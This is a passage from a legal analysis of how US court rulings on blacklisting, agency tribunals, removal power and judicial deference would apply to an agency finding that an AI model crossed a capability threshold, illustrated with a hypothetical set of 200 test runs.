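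One finding was that DJI knowingly received Chinese government assistance through science and technology efforts begun by the military's industrial planners. In the public part of its report, the Pentagon explained that a planning agency with military links had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to a news article, such centres enjoy tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan. DJI objected that this showed only that it was eligible for benefits. The court thought the Secretary could reasonably infer that DJI had received them, because the article said that centres "enjoy" the benefits and a company would be expected to use a lower tax rate if it had one. The article also described DJI's long history of seeking other subsidies. This was substantial evidence, which an unsupported denial in DJI's brief could not rebut.

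DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had the same status. The court answered that an agency must explain why it treats similar cases differently once it has taken a position on them, but need not investigate every comparable company before it lists one. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing, as Anthropic did when Commerce restricted Fable 5, that a rival's untested model is just as capable. The argument would be much stronger if the agency had tested the rival's model and cleared it.

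The other finding was that DJI "contributes to the Chinese defense industrial base". The Pentagon had redacted everything in that section of its report except the heading. It had filed the full version with the district judge ex parte and in camera, but he did not read it. He upheld the finding using arguments from the government's brief and facts from other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed, because the Pentagon's redacted reason might have had nothing to do with those facts. The appeal judges declined to be the first to read the secret version and sent the case back to the district court, which may now examine it and decide how much, if any, DJI or its lawyers may see.

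DJI's win is therefore limited, since the judge could read the redacted passage, find it convincing and uphold the listing. The company's lawyer, Derek Shaffer, told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that it was hard to have to guess at the government's reasons. His team had asked for access through a colleague with a top-secret clearance.

### Stigma-plus, and why Hesai won

DJI also argued that the Pentagon should have warned it, but lost on that point. Four days later, Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars, won on the same issue in its challenge to the same list. Judge Garcia wrote both unanimous opinions, for different panels. The companies relied on different parts of a doctrine called stigma-plus.

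Damage to reputation does not by itself entitle anyone to due process. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man named on a police flyer of "active shoplifters" had no due process claim. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in liquor stores saying that a named woman could not buy alcohol, and the Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing. The difference was that the posting changed her legal rights as well as embarrassing her. In the D.C. Circuit, a company can meet this "stigma-plus" requirement by showing either that the government automatically excluded it from some category of contracts or another legal benefit, or that the stigma is so severe that it largely prevents the company from doing business.

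DJI relied on the second theory. It had lost two large American customers, and some states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But by one estimate it still held 90% of the world's consumer market, so the listing had not driven it out of business. DJI mentioned that it could no longer sell to the Defense Department but did not argue that this exclusion was enough, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

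In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Hesai argued, and Garcia (2026) held, that the listing both harmed the company's reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain contracts, grants and loans. Hesai did not have to name a contract it meant to seek, because losing the right to compete was enough. DJI faced much the same statutory exclusions, so it might well have won had it made the same argument.

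The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon removed it that October and immediately relisted it on new grounds, without first showing the company the unclassified evidence. In court, the government said that advance notice might let companies hide their ownership or move assets into new firms. The judges asked how notifying Hesai would do that, since its shares traded publicly and it already knew of the Pentagon's interest. They contrasted Hesai's situation with a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner could have moved it out of reach.

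In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found any violation harmless because Hesai had already sent the Pentagon two letters in its defence and did not say what else it would have submitted. The judge added that the dispute was mainly about the meaning of the statute and the adequacy of the evidence, not about complicated facts. The D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning because Hesai had not been able to answer the new evidence before the decision, and the court could not presume that an answer would have made no difference. The company did not need to show what evidence it would have offered.

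This matters for AI because a developer often cannot say what it would have submitted until it sees how the agency ran the tests. Even under the district judge's stricter approach, a developer might do better than Hesai did, because a dispute over how many tasks a model completed is factual.

Winning did not take Hesai off the list. The D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the designation, as it had done in the terrorist cases, and the Pentagon had in any case named both companies again in June 2026. James Tysse, Hesai's lawyer, told Todd that the ruling could affect similar government lists. (Anthropic raised due process against its own designation as well.)

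### A finding based on classified tests

Suppose the 40 tasks in the running example come from a weapons laboratory and the agency classifies them. Under *Hesai*, the agency would have to tell the developer that a finding was coming and hand over any unclassified material, which might include the number of runs, the version of the model, the tools and the scoring rule. The developer could then submit its own result of 84 successes before the agency decided. The developer would probably not need to show stigma-plus, because an order to stop training directly restricts what it may do with its own property. If the finding only barred the developer from government contracts, *Hesai* would apply. A published score with no legal effect would be more like the shoplifting flyer.

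In at least one respect, secrecy would harm a developer more than it harmed the companies and groups in these cases. The Mojahedin knew whether they had trained suicide bombers, and DJI presumably knows whether it received subsidies, but a developer cannot know how its model will perform on tasks the developer has never seen. A developer told only that its model succeeded in 112 of 200 secret runs could test the model on similar tasks but could not check the agency's result.

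If the tasks contain dangerous knowledge, such as details of an unrepaired weakness in a power network, classification is an obvious way to protect them. If the agency just wants to reuse the test without developers training on it, the cases above help it less, because those cases protect classified material. In the 2010 case, the State Department accepted that it should redact only legitimately classified information. For unclassified tasks, a judge could issue a protective order that lets outside experts see them but keeps them from anyone who trains models. The agency could also disclose the tasks it has used and write new ones. That would be expensive, but it would eventually have to replace them anyway as models improve.

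Withholding the model's answers protects less than withholding the questions or the scoring key, because the developer could probably get its model to produce similar answers. The answers might still reveal the questions, however, so the agency would have to edit the answers before disclosing them.

The agency could act without notice if it showed a particularised need. Its strongest case would be against a developer about to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall them once others have copied them. This resembles the case of the yacht that might sail away. A company that keeps its model on its own servers poses less risk, though the agency might have evidence that it planned to move the weights abroad. Even then, a short freeze with a prompt hearing would usually be enough, and the FRONTIER Act bill's provisional orders follow that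 pattern.

If the classified test is the agency's only evidence, the developer can raise the question the D.C. Circuit left open in 2010. The agency would be wise to avoid that question by also running an unclassified test that could support the finding by itself. This may be impossible for the most dangerous capabilities, but it is probably feasible for research engineering, where most tasks require no classified information.

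### Letting someone test the evidence

When the agency relies on classified tests, a judge may have to read them alone. A judge reading 200 logs could easily miss a hint from a tester that amounted to "material human assistance", but one of the developer's engineers might see it at once. Courts and legislatures have tried several ways to show the government's evidence to an opponent.

An unclassified summary is the simplest way to give notice without disclosing secret evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012) that the Treasury should have offered an Oregon charity such a summary, or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, unless it had a good reason not to. The court found the error harmless. The D.C. Circuit has been less generous, so a developer based in California might prefer to sue in the Ninth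 Circuit if the statute allows it. But the agency writes the summary, and a developer could not contest one that said only "the model succeeded in 56% of runs." A useful summary would describe each type of task, the help the testers gave and how they scored partial success.

A cleared lawyer can read the real logs and argue about them in a closed hearing, but cannot discuss them with the client's engineers, who are most likely to find a mistake. An American AI developer should be able to fix this more easily than DJI, because some developers already do classified work and employ cleared technical staff. But the government decides who gets a clearance, and courts seldom review those decisions. In 2025 the President ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he objected to, and district judges struck down four of the orders that year. A developer would be safer if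 the judge could choose from lawyers and experts who already had clearances.

Britain uses special advocates, who are cleared lawyers appointed to represent the excluded party's interests without being its own lawyers. They can speak to the party freely before seeing the secret evidence, but normally need permission afterwards. A group of 35 British MPs and peers challenged the Mojahedin's place on the United Kingdom's terrorist list before a tribunal that allows for special advocates, and won. In 2008 the Court of Appeal found no reliable evidence in either the open or the secret material that the Mojahedin still intended to use terrorism. In 2010 the American courts were still reviewing the designation of much the same organisation. The comparison does not prove that the advocates made the difference, since the two governments may have held different evidence.

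In a dispute over AI tests, a special advocate would need a security-cleared engineer more than another lawyer. The advocate could ask the developer in advance which prompting errors and scoring faults to look for, and the engineer could then search the logs for them. This would work reasonably well for faults the developer can predict, but would do little to catch a fault that only someone who built the model would notice in its output. It is therefore better to let the developer's own cleared staff examine the output where the government can safely do so.

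A developer's access to classified evidence would depend heavily on how Congress worded an AI statute. Under the terrorist-list statute, classified information "shall not be subject to disclosure" except to the court. The statute behind the Pentagon's list provides only that the government "may" submit it ex parte and in camera, and the D.C. Circuit left the district judge free to consider giving DJI's lawyers access. If an AI statute copied the terrorist-list wording, the developer would have to argue that the Constitution requires more disclosure than Congress allowed.

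## Constitutional attacks on agencies' own tribunals, 2018 to 2026

A developer with little hope of disproving the agency's test results can instead attack the body that made the finding. It might argue that the official who decided the case was wrongly appointed, that the President had too little control over the agency, or that the Constitution reserves the dispute for a court. None of these arguments depends on what the model can do. The Supreme Court has accepted versions of all three since 2018, but not in a case about AI, so applying them to AI is again an argument by analogy.

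### How an agency tries its own cases

In a formal case, agency staff investigate a company, bring charges and argue them before an administrative law judge (ALJ), who works for the same agency. The ALJ hears witnesses, may admit hearsay and other evidence that a court would exclude, and writes an initial decision. The company can appeal to the head of the agency, who may take a different view of the facts. The case normally reaches a court only after that appeal, and the court reviews whether substantial evidence supports the agency's decision.

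The APA bars the staff who prosecuted a case from advising on the decision, and an agency needs good cause to dismiss an ALJ. But the head of the agency may both approve the charges and decide the appeal. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about a state medical board, the Supreme Court held that combining these roles does not by itself violate due process.

Critics point to the SEC, which won about 90% of its in-house cases but 69% of those it took to court, according to a study cited by SCOTUSblog. The gap is limited evidence of bias, because the SEC chose where to bring many of its cases and may have brought different kinds of cases in-house.

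### Who appointed the judge?

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges (ALJs) were "officers" under the Constitution, so SEC staff could not appoint them. Only the President, a court or the head of a department can appoint a lesser officer, meaning someone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority. The SEC's ALJs met that definition because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that could become final. An ALJ selected by SEC staff had found that Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, misled clients. Because Lucia had objected to the appointment in time, he got a new hearing before a different judge.

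In the running example, the official who decides that 112 successes meet the threshold is probably an officer, while testers who only run the 40 tasks probably are not. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) adds a limit on how much such an official can decide alone. Patent judges had been issuing rulings that no superior could change, so the Court gave the Senate-confirmed head of the Patent Office the power to review them. A panel of AI experts whose findings nobody in the department could overturn would have the same defect.

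An agency that relies on private evaluators may face a related objection, that it has given government power to a private party. Hickman and colleagues explain that in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let a private company help run a telecommunications subsidy fund because the FCC remained in control. An agency could probably hire a laboratory on similar terms if its own officials checked the scoring and made the finding themselves.

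### Going to court before the agency decides

Until *Axon v. FTC* (2023), a company had to go through the agency's whole proceeding before a court would hear objections like these. The FTC had brought an in-house case against Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, over its purchase of a competitor. Axon sued in district court, arguing that the FTC's ALJs were too hard to remove and that the agency should not be both prosecutor and judge.

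The Supreme Court held unanimously that the district court could hear the suit. If the tribunal was illegitimate, having to appear before it was a harm that no later appeal could undo. Axon's objections were also unrelated to whether the purchase hurt competition, and the FTC had no special knowledge of constitutional law. The Court did not decide whether the objections were right.

A developer could therefore sue as soon as the agency opened a formal case, though its complaints about the scoring would have to wait for final agency action. But in the running example the halt on training begins only with a positive finding, so an injunction that stopped the tribunal would also postpone the halt.

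Appeals courts disagree about when to grant such an injunction, so a developer that could choose where to sue would choose Texas. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld injunctions stopping the National Labor Relations Board's cases against SpaceX and two other employers because the law probably gave board members and ALJs too much protection from removal. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit refused an injunction to Leachco, a maker of infant cushions, because the company had not shown that facing such officials would cause it irreparable harm.

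### *Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) took a class of cases away from agencies' own tribunals. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, who ran investment funds, of misdescribing his strategies, lying about the funds' auditor and inflating the funds' value to collect larger fees. It sought civil penalties in-house, which Congress had allowed it to do against people like him since 2010. Its final order in 2020 fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that they were entitled to a jury trial in federal court.

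The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". Chief Justice Roberts first asked whether the SEC's claim was "legal in nature", meaning the sort of claim that English courts of law heard with juries. In courts of equity, by contrast, a judge sat alone and typically granted remedies such as injunctions. In the opinion, which Hickman and colleagues reproduce, Roberts called the remedy "all but dispositive", because only a court of law could impose a penalty meant to punish and deter. He said the claim itself confirmed this, because Congress had borrowed the concept of fraud from the common law, even though statutory and common-law fraud differ in detail.

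Roberts then considered the exception for "public rights", which lets Congress assign certain disputes to an agency without a jury. He conceded that the Court had never fully defined the exception. It covers matters that the executive and legislature could historically have decided by themselves, and the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, tribal relations, public lands, public benefits and patents. A fraud claim about dealings between private people in an existing market fell outside the exception, and neither the government's role as plaintiff nor the efficiency of an agency hearing changed that.

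The SEC's best precedent was *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), in which the Court had allowed an agency to fine employers under workplace safety rules without a jury. Roberts distinguished it because those rules resembled "a detailed building code" and did not come from the common law. He did not overrule the decision or say whether other cases had already undermined it. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, counted more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties, any of which a company might now challenge.

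### What lower courts have done

Matthew Wiener's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that most lower courts now ask whether the agency's claim closely resembles one that existed at common law when the Constitution was ratified. Wiener thinks judges can reasonably disagree about the answer, because it depends on how they describe a modern regulation and how close a match they require.

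The Fifth Circuit has readily found that agency claims resemble common-law ones. In *Intuit v. FTC* it held that the FTC could not try a deceptive advertising claim in-house, according to Legis1's summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). The Third Circuit ruled both ways in 2025. It upheld an aviation agency's fine on Axalta, a paint company, for a faulty shipment of hazardous material, because the shipping rules were technical, like those in *Atlas Roofing*. But it ruled that the Labor Department could not decide in-house whether Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, owed back wages and penalties over its treatment of visa workers, because the claim resembled one for breach of contract. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case on the department's power to decide such wage claims, which may clarify what counts as a public right.

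The number of cases at stake is also disputed. *Beyond Jarkesy*, Yeatman's survey for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against agencies, found that only 1.5% of agency proceedings in fiscal 2022 involved private rights. The percentage is low partly because most proceedings are benefits and immigration cases. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, puts the yearly number at roughly 13,000, an estimate it describes as deliberately broad. That many cases would still be a heavy load for federal courts, which hold only a few thousand civil trials a year, though most would presumably settle.

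### The phone companies' fines

In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. It decided both cases through written exchanges, without an evidentiary hearing. In its order against AT&T, the FCC wrote that the company "IS LIABLE" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Both companies paid under protest and appealed, citing *Jarkesy*. AT&T won in the Fifth Circuit, which compared the FCC's claim to one for negligence, while Verizon lost in the Second Circuit.

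On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC, 8 to 1, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC's orders fining the companies did not oblige them to pay. If a company does not pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue for the money, and it must prove the violation to a jury from the beginning. At that trial, according to the opinion, quoted by Faegre Drinker (2026), "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The FCC cannot seize the money, charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The companies argued that they could not realistically defy their main regulator. The Court rejected this argument, noting that criminal defendants face harder choices when they decide whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas agreed with this reading of the Seventh Amendment and dissented only because he would have returned the payments, which the companies had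 made in the honest belief that they had to.

The ruling protects fewer agencies than the vote suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that one brief counted at least eleven other statutes with similar procedures, but under most regulatory statutes a court defers to the agency's findings of fact. The Court also did not address the Fifth Circuit's comparison with negligence, because the government had stopped arguing that its claim concerned a public right. Companies may now fight more fines before paying them, as the head of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a libertarian-leaning group, predicted to the Associated Press (2026).

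### The finding, the halt and the fine

Suppose the agency in the running example makes its finding, orders a halt to the developer's next training run, and fines the developer $20 million for starting the run anyway. *Jarkesy* affects the finding, the order, and the fine differently.

A bare finding about what an AI system can do is the safest from a jury-trial challenge. It imposes no penalty, and a question such as whether a machine can do a week's research has no counterpart in common law claims. *FCC v. AT&T* also confirms that an agency may make initial findings without a jury if a jury can later decide the facts afresh before anyone has to pay.

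The developer probably has no right to a jury trial over the halt, because the halt works like an injunction. The developer might still argue that a judge must order it. Hickman and colleagues observe that *Jarkesy* relied interchangeably on the Seventh Amendment and on Article III, which gives the judicial power to the courts and does not distinguish legal remedies from equitable ones. On that view, only a court could stop a company from using its own computers. This would extend *Jarkesy* considerably, since agencies have long grounded aircraft and suspended licences for safety reasons. The argument would be even harder to make against a ban on exporting a model, because foreign commerce is already on the list of public rights.

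The fine is the part most open to challenge because its purpose is to punish, which makes it legal in nature. The outcome would then depend on whether the public-rights exception applies. The government would compare the order to a building code and cite *Atlas Roofing*. The developer would argue that it is really accused of carelessness with something dangerous, which is close to negligence. Under present law, the government seems to have the stronger argument if the offence is simply training without approval. Its argument would be much weaker if the agency fined the developer for lying about its test results, because *Jarkesy* was about misrepresentation.

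Even if the fine goes to a jury, the jury might never hear about the 200 runs. The government could argue that it need only prove the developer ignored a halt order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for selling beef above the wartime price limit, even though the defendants could not dispute the limit at their trial. They could have challenged it earlier in a special court. A developer would reply that after *FCC v. AT&T* an agency's unreviewed findings of fact cannot settle a penalty case in advance. No court has reconciled the two decisions for a case like this one.

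State agencies are less vulnerable to these challenges because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury trial to the states. Anyone claiming a constitutional right to a jury before paying New York's daily fines for missing disclosure statements would have to rely on the state's constitution.

### An expert agency the President can dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the FTC without alleging the inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance that the law required for removal. On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this requirement was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected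 FTC members because their work was supposedly more judicial and legislative than executive. The majority classed the FTC's in-house trials as executive, along with its rules and lawsuits.

Congress therefore almost certainly cannot give a commission of AI experts the power to make binding findings and also protect its members from removal when the President disagrees with them. The same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, but a new AI agency would have no such history. The majority left Congress more room to protect people at bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might be able to protect the scientists at a testing institute that measures models and reports the scores, provided an official whom the President can remove makes the binding finding.

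Most agency findings would survive a developer's challenge based on *Slaughter*. If an AI statute protected the agency's head from removal, a court would probably strike out that protection and leave the rest of the law in force. Under *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the developer would also have to show that the protection had harmed it, for example because the President wanted to remove the official and could not.

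*Slaughter* creates a different risk for developers, because a President can now dismiss an agency head for making a finding against a favoured company, or for refusing to make one against a critic. Under *State Farm* a court could still set aside a politically motivated finding, but the developer would need evidence of the motive in the record.

The law on removing ALJs is unsettled. The Fifth Circuit held in Jarkesy's case that the SEC's ALJs had too much protection from removal, and the Supreme Court did not review that holding. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the *Slaughter* ruling may also affect ALJs. Hickman and colleagues ask whether a company would get a fairer hearing from a judge whom the accusing agency could dismiss without cause.

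### In defence of agency tribunals

Sotomayor's dissent in *Jarkesy* argued mainly from history that Congress had let agencies impose penalties for generations and that the Court had approved each time. Others defend the system as quicker and better informed. After the FCC ruling, Earthjustice's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Agencies’ Authority to Protect the Public* praised procedures that let agencies use their expertise while keeping a fair hearing in court.

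Expertise would matter a good deal in an AI case. Jurors would have to decide whether a tester's prompt amounted to human assistance, and two juries could easily disagree about nearly identical prompts. But juries already decide patent and medical malpractice cases with the help of expert witnesses. Little (2023) complains in *The SEC's Bleak House of Cards* that Jarkesy spent more than a decade in the SEC's process, which weakens the claim that agency tribunals are faster. Speed is a much better argument for letting an agency halt a training run than for letting it collect a fine, since the run may finish before a trial can begin, while a fine can be collected after one.

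### Drafting around the problem

A legislature could follow that distinction by making the halt effective at once, subject to prompt judicial review, and copying the FCC's procedure for fines, with no interest or other penalty for refusing to pay before a jury trial. Anthropic's draft bill would avoid the Article III objection to the halt as well, because a judge would have to order the suspension. If Congress feared that the Justice Department would decline to sue, it could let the agency bring its own cases, an option the Congressional Research Service also describes.

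A statute could also let the developer choose between the agency's tribunal and a jury. The choice would have to be free, and Mazzone (2026) expects the question of when defendants can waive the jury right to reach the Supreme Court. Some lawyers argue that companies holding a government licence have already consented to agency hearings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling*. An AI statute that relied on this argument would depend on the outcome of cases that were still pending when that article appeared.

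The wording of the offences also matters. "Shall not begin a covered training run without approval" resembles a building code, whereas "shall not recklessly endanger the public" invites comparison with the common law. Congress should also require the department head to appoint the hearing officers, and it should give a Senate-confirmed official the power to review their decisions.

After *Slaughter*, Congress will find it harder to write independence into a statute, but it can still control procedure. It could require the agency to publish its testers' scores before the agency's head decides, which would make political interference easier to prove. For a commission, the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance or a supermajority vote. Either rule would make a partisan finding less likely, but it could also let a few absent or unwilling members prevent any finding,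 even about a dangerous model.

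## Law or fact: applying a capability definition after Loper Bright, 2024 to 2026

A threshold's wording also affects how closely a judge will review a finding that a model has crossed it. In the running example, the agency must decide whether a model can complete at least half of certain week-long tasks "without material human assistance". Before June 2024, a federal court might well have accepted any reasonable reading the agency gave those words. Judges now decide for themselves what such words mean, though they still defer to the agency on what happened in its tests. Disputes would often fall between these two questions, such as whether a tester's hint was "material".

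### What replaced Chevron

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the EPA decided to treat a whole plant as one source. The Supreme Court upheld that decision and set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if it had, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts typically used this framework where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law.

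With that power, the agency in the running example could have decided that advice a tester writes into the opening prompt is not "assistance", and a later administration could have reversed that decision. A court would have had to accept each reading in turn if both were reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. The Supreme Court considered only whether to keep *Chevron*, and six justices voted to overrule it. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguous statute still has a best reading, which judges must find themselves, and that ambiguity is often accidental, so it does not show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it.

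Judges may still give weight to the agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. A reading that rests on facts within the agency's expertise may be especially informative. An AI agency would therefore do well to publish its reading of "material human assistance" soon after the statute passes and keep to it, because a reading that first appears in an order halting a training run would carry less weight.

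Congress can also give an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it, as *State Farm* requires. The agency in the running example would argue that "material" is such a word. The developer would answer that judges have applied "material" in contract and securities cases for generations and can interpret it without the agency's help.

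Loper Bright did not change how courts review findings of fact. The Supreme Court noted that the APA requires deferential review of an agency's factfinding and policymaking. A judge who interprets "material" independently must still defer to the agency's count of 112 successful runs.

### Taking the definition apart

The meaning of "material human assistance" is a question of law. A judge would decide whether "assistance" includes advice in the opening prompt, and whether help is "material" whenever it changes the result or only when it supplies the central idea. Whether "half of tasks" can mean half of runs is also a question of law, like the meaning of "supply chain risk" in Anthropic's lawsuits. If the agency misinterprets the definition, accurate test results will not be enough to uphold its finding.

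The number of successful runs, what the testers typed, and when they typed it are questions of fact. The developer could win on these points only by showing that the agency's findings had no reasonable basis in the record.

Whether a tester's help was material is a mixed question, because it applies a legal standard to facts. Suppose the logs show that testers sent the model messages during 30 of its 112 successful runs. Some messages only told it to continue, while others pointed out a corrupted data file. The success rate is 56% if none of this help was material, and 41% (82 of 200 runs) if all of it was. Even if runs are the right unit, the finding stands only if no more than 12 of the 30 runs involved material help.

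If neither side disputes what the testers typed and the judge decides the mixed question afresh, the developer needs to persuade the judge that the help in 13 runs was material. If the judge instead defers, the developer must show that no reasonable official could have called that help immaterial, which is much harder.

### How courts classify mixed questions

In *U.S. Bank v. Lakeridge* (2018), a retired surgeon had paid $5,000 for a $2.76 million claim against a bankrupt company. He was in a relationship with one of its officers, so the bankruptcy judge had to decide whether the two had dealt at arm's length. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an appeals court should overturn the judge's answer only for clear error. Appeals courts decide a mixed question of law and fact afresh when answering it requires developing a legal principle that will guide later cases. They defer when the question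 mostly requires weighing the details of one case, because the judge who heard the evidence is better placed to do that.

By that test, the question about the 30 runs looks closer to one of fact, because someone has to read each log and judge what the model would have done without the hint. But *Lakeridge* divided work between two courts, and the APA's instruction that courts decide questions of law does not apply to that division.

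A developer would prefer *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020). Two men whom the government had ordered deported for drug crimes asked to reopen their cases after the deadline. Federal law let courts review only "questions of law" in such cases. The Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that this phrase covered whether the men had been diligent enough, given undisputed facts. The developer could argue that if applying a standard to settled facts is a "question of law", the APA requires a judge to decide whether the testers' help was material.

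Two later rulings weaken that argument. One is *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), brought by two veterans who had sought benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is roughly balanced. The two veterans wanted a reviewing court to decide afresh whether the evidence in their cases was roughly balanced. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 7 to 2, because that decision mostly involves weighing evidence.

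The other is the Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided on 4 March 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his family after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of his relatives. An immigration judge believed him but found that these events did not amount to "persecution", which he had to show to qualify for asylum. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must review that whole conclusion for substantial evidence, including how the law applied to undisputed facts. Justice Jackson also explained that *Guerrero-Lasprilla* concerned whether a court could hear an issue, not how closely the court should review it.

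The decision rested on the immigration statute, which makes the agency's factual findings binding on a court unless the evidence would force any reasonable person to decide the other way. The Court read an earlier version the same way in 1992, and Congress then wrote that standard into the law. *Urias-Orellana* therefore does not settle which standard applies under a statute without such a clause. The Court dismissed the family's *Loper Bright* argument in a footnote, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026). *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, concludes that how courts should review mixed questions in general will have to wait for another case.

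The family had also accepted the agency's legal test, under which death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm. The government agreed that a court would review a challenge to the test itself de novo. A developer should therefore challenge both the agency's definition of "material" and its application to particular runs.

### What Loper Bright left unanswered

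The justices discussed mixed questions in *Loper Bright* but did not settle how to review them. Roberts had to account for two decisions from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred to agencies on the application of a statute. *Gray v. Powell* (1941) concerned whether a railway was a "producer" of coal when it burned coal from mines it had contracts with. *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944) concerned whether newspaper vendors were "employees" with a right to bargain collectively. Roberts described this deference as occasional, inconsistent and limited to decisions that depended closely on the facts. An AI agency would say that "material assistance" is a term like "producer" or "employee", since it must also fit many different situations.

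Justice Kagan asked in dissent whether courts would still defer to agencies when law and fact are entwined. She suspected the majority did not intend this, because it would preserve much of *Chevron*. The majority did not answer her. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, thinks the majority may well have intended such deference, noting that only Justice Gorsuch wrote against it and that nobody joined his opinion. That is weak evidence, since justices have many reasons for not joining a separate opinion.

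Desai has a better argument from ordinary trials, where a judge explains what negligence means and a jury decides whether a particular driver was negligent. He also points to a 2024 electricity regulation case in which the D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's reading of a statute but let the agency apply the correct one, because applying it might require the agency's technical knowledge. A court reviewing an AI finding could likewise rule that advice in a prompt counts as assistance, then have the agency review the logs again.

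How the agency writes its decision may affect the outcome. If it dismisses all 30 interventions because "comments from testers are never material", it has announced a general rule about what the statute means, which a judge would probably review afresh. If it instead explains for each run why the model would have succeeded anyway, its decision looks much more like factfinding. The developer would then search the explanations for an unstated general rule.

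### Bolinder's two steps

Bolinder, who represented the fishing companies at an earlier stage of *Loper Bright*, worries that courts will restore *Chevron* by blurring this line. He wants judges to decide first, without deference, what power the statute gives the agency and whether the agency stayed within it. They would then decide, with deference, whether the agency used that power reasonably.

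Bolinder finds the division in *Seven County*, the railway case. A federal statute requires a "detailed" environmental study, and the Supreme Court treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question for judges but left the choice of which details to include in a given study largely to the agency. When *Loper Bright* returned to the lower courts, government lawyers tried to extend this reasoning to a clause allowing "necessary and appropriate" fishing rules. They argued that a court decides what those words mean but the agency decides which measures are necessary and appropriate. Bolinder objects that this gives back to the agency the power the lawyers had just conceded to the court. He argues that the duty to produce a "detailed" study is only procedural, whereas the fishing clause determines what the government may make people do.

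An AI agency would probably make the same argument about the word "material". Bolinder's answer would be stronger in that case than in *Seven County*, because a capability threshold determines whether a company may train its next model.

His example of a court that got it right is *Zimmer Radio v. FCC* (2025), from a federal appeals court in the Midwest. The judges interpreted the word "competition" themselves, found that Congress had let the FCC decide how much competition to consider when reviewing its media ownership rules, and deferred to its view of the market. Later in the opinion, they gave the FCC no deference on the meaning of "modify" and rejected its reading.

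The two steps are harder to separate than this suggests. Bolinder calls the "competition" ruling a close case. In *Urias-Orellana*, Justice Jackson observed that even the appeals courts that tried to separate law from fact had not always done so carefully. With a word like "material", how much the agency decides also depends on how detailed a definition the judge writes. "Help without which the model would probably have failed" leaves the agency to judge each of the 30 runs, while a definition that covered every kind of hint would leave it almost nothing to decide. Bolinder's method still requires the judge to settle the meaning first and state it openly, so that the agency and developers know what to apply next time.

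### Three ways to write a threshold

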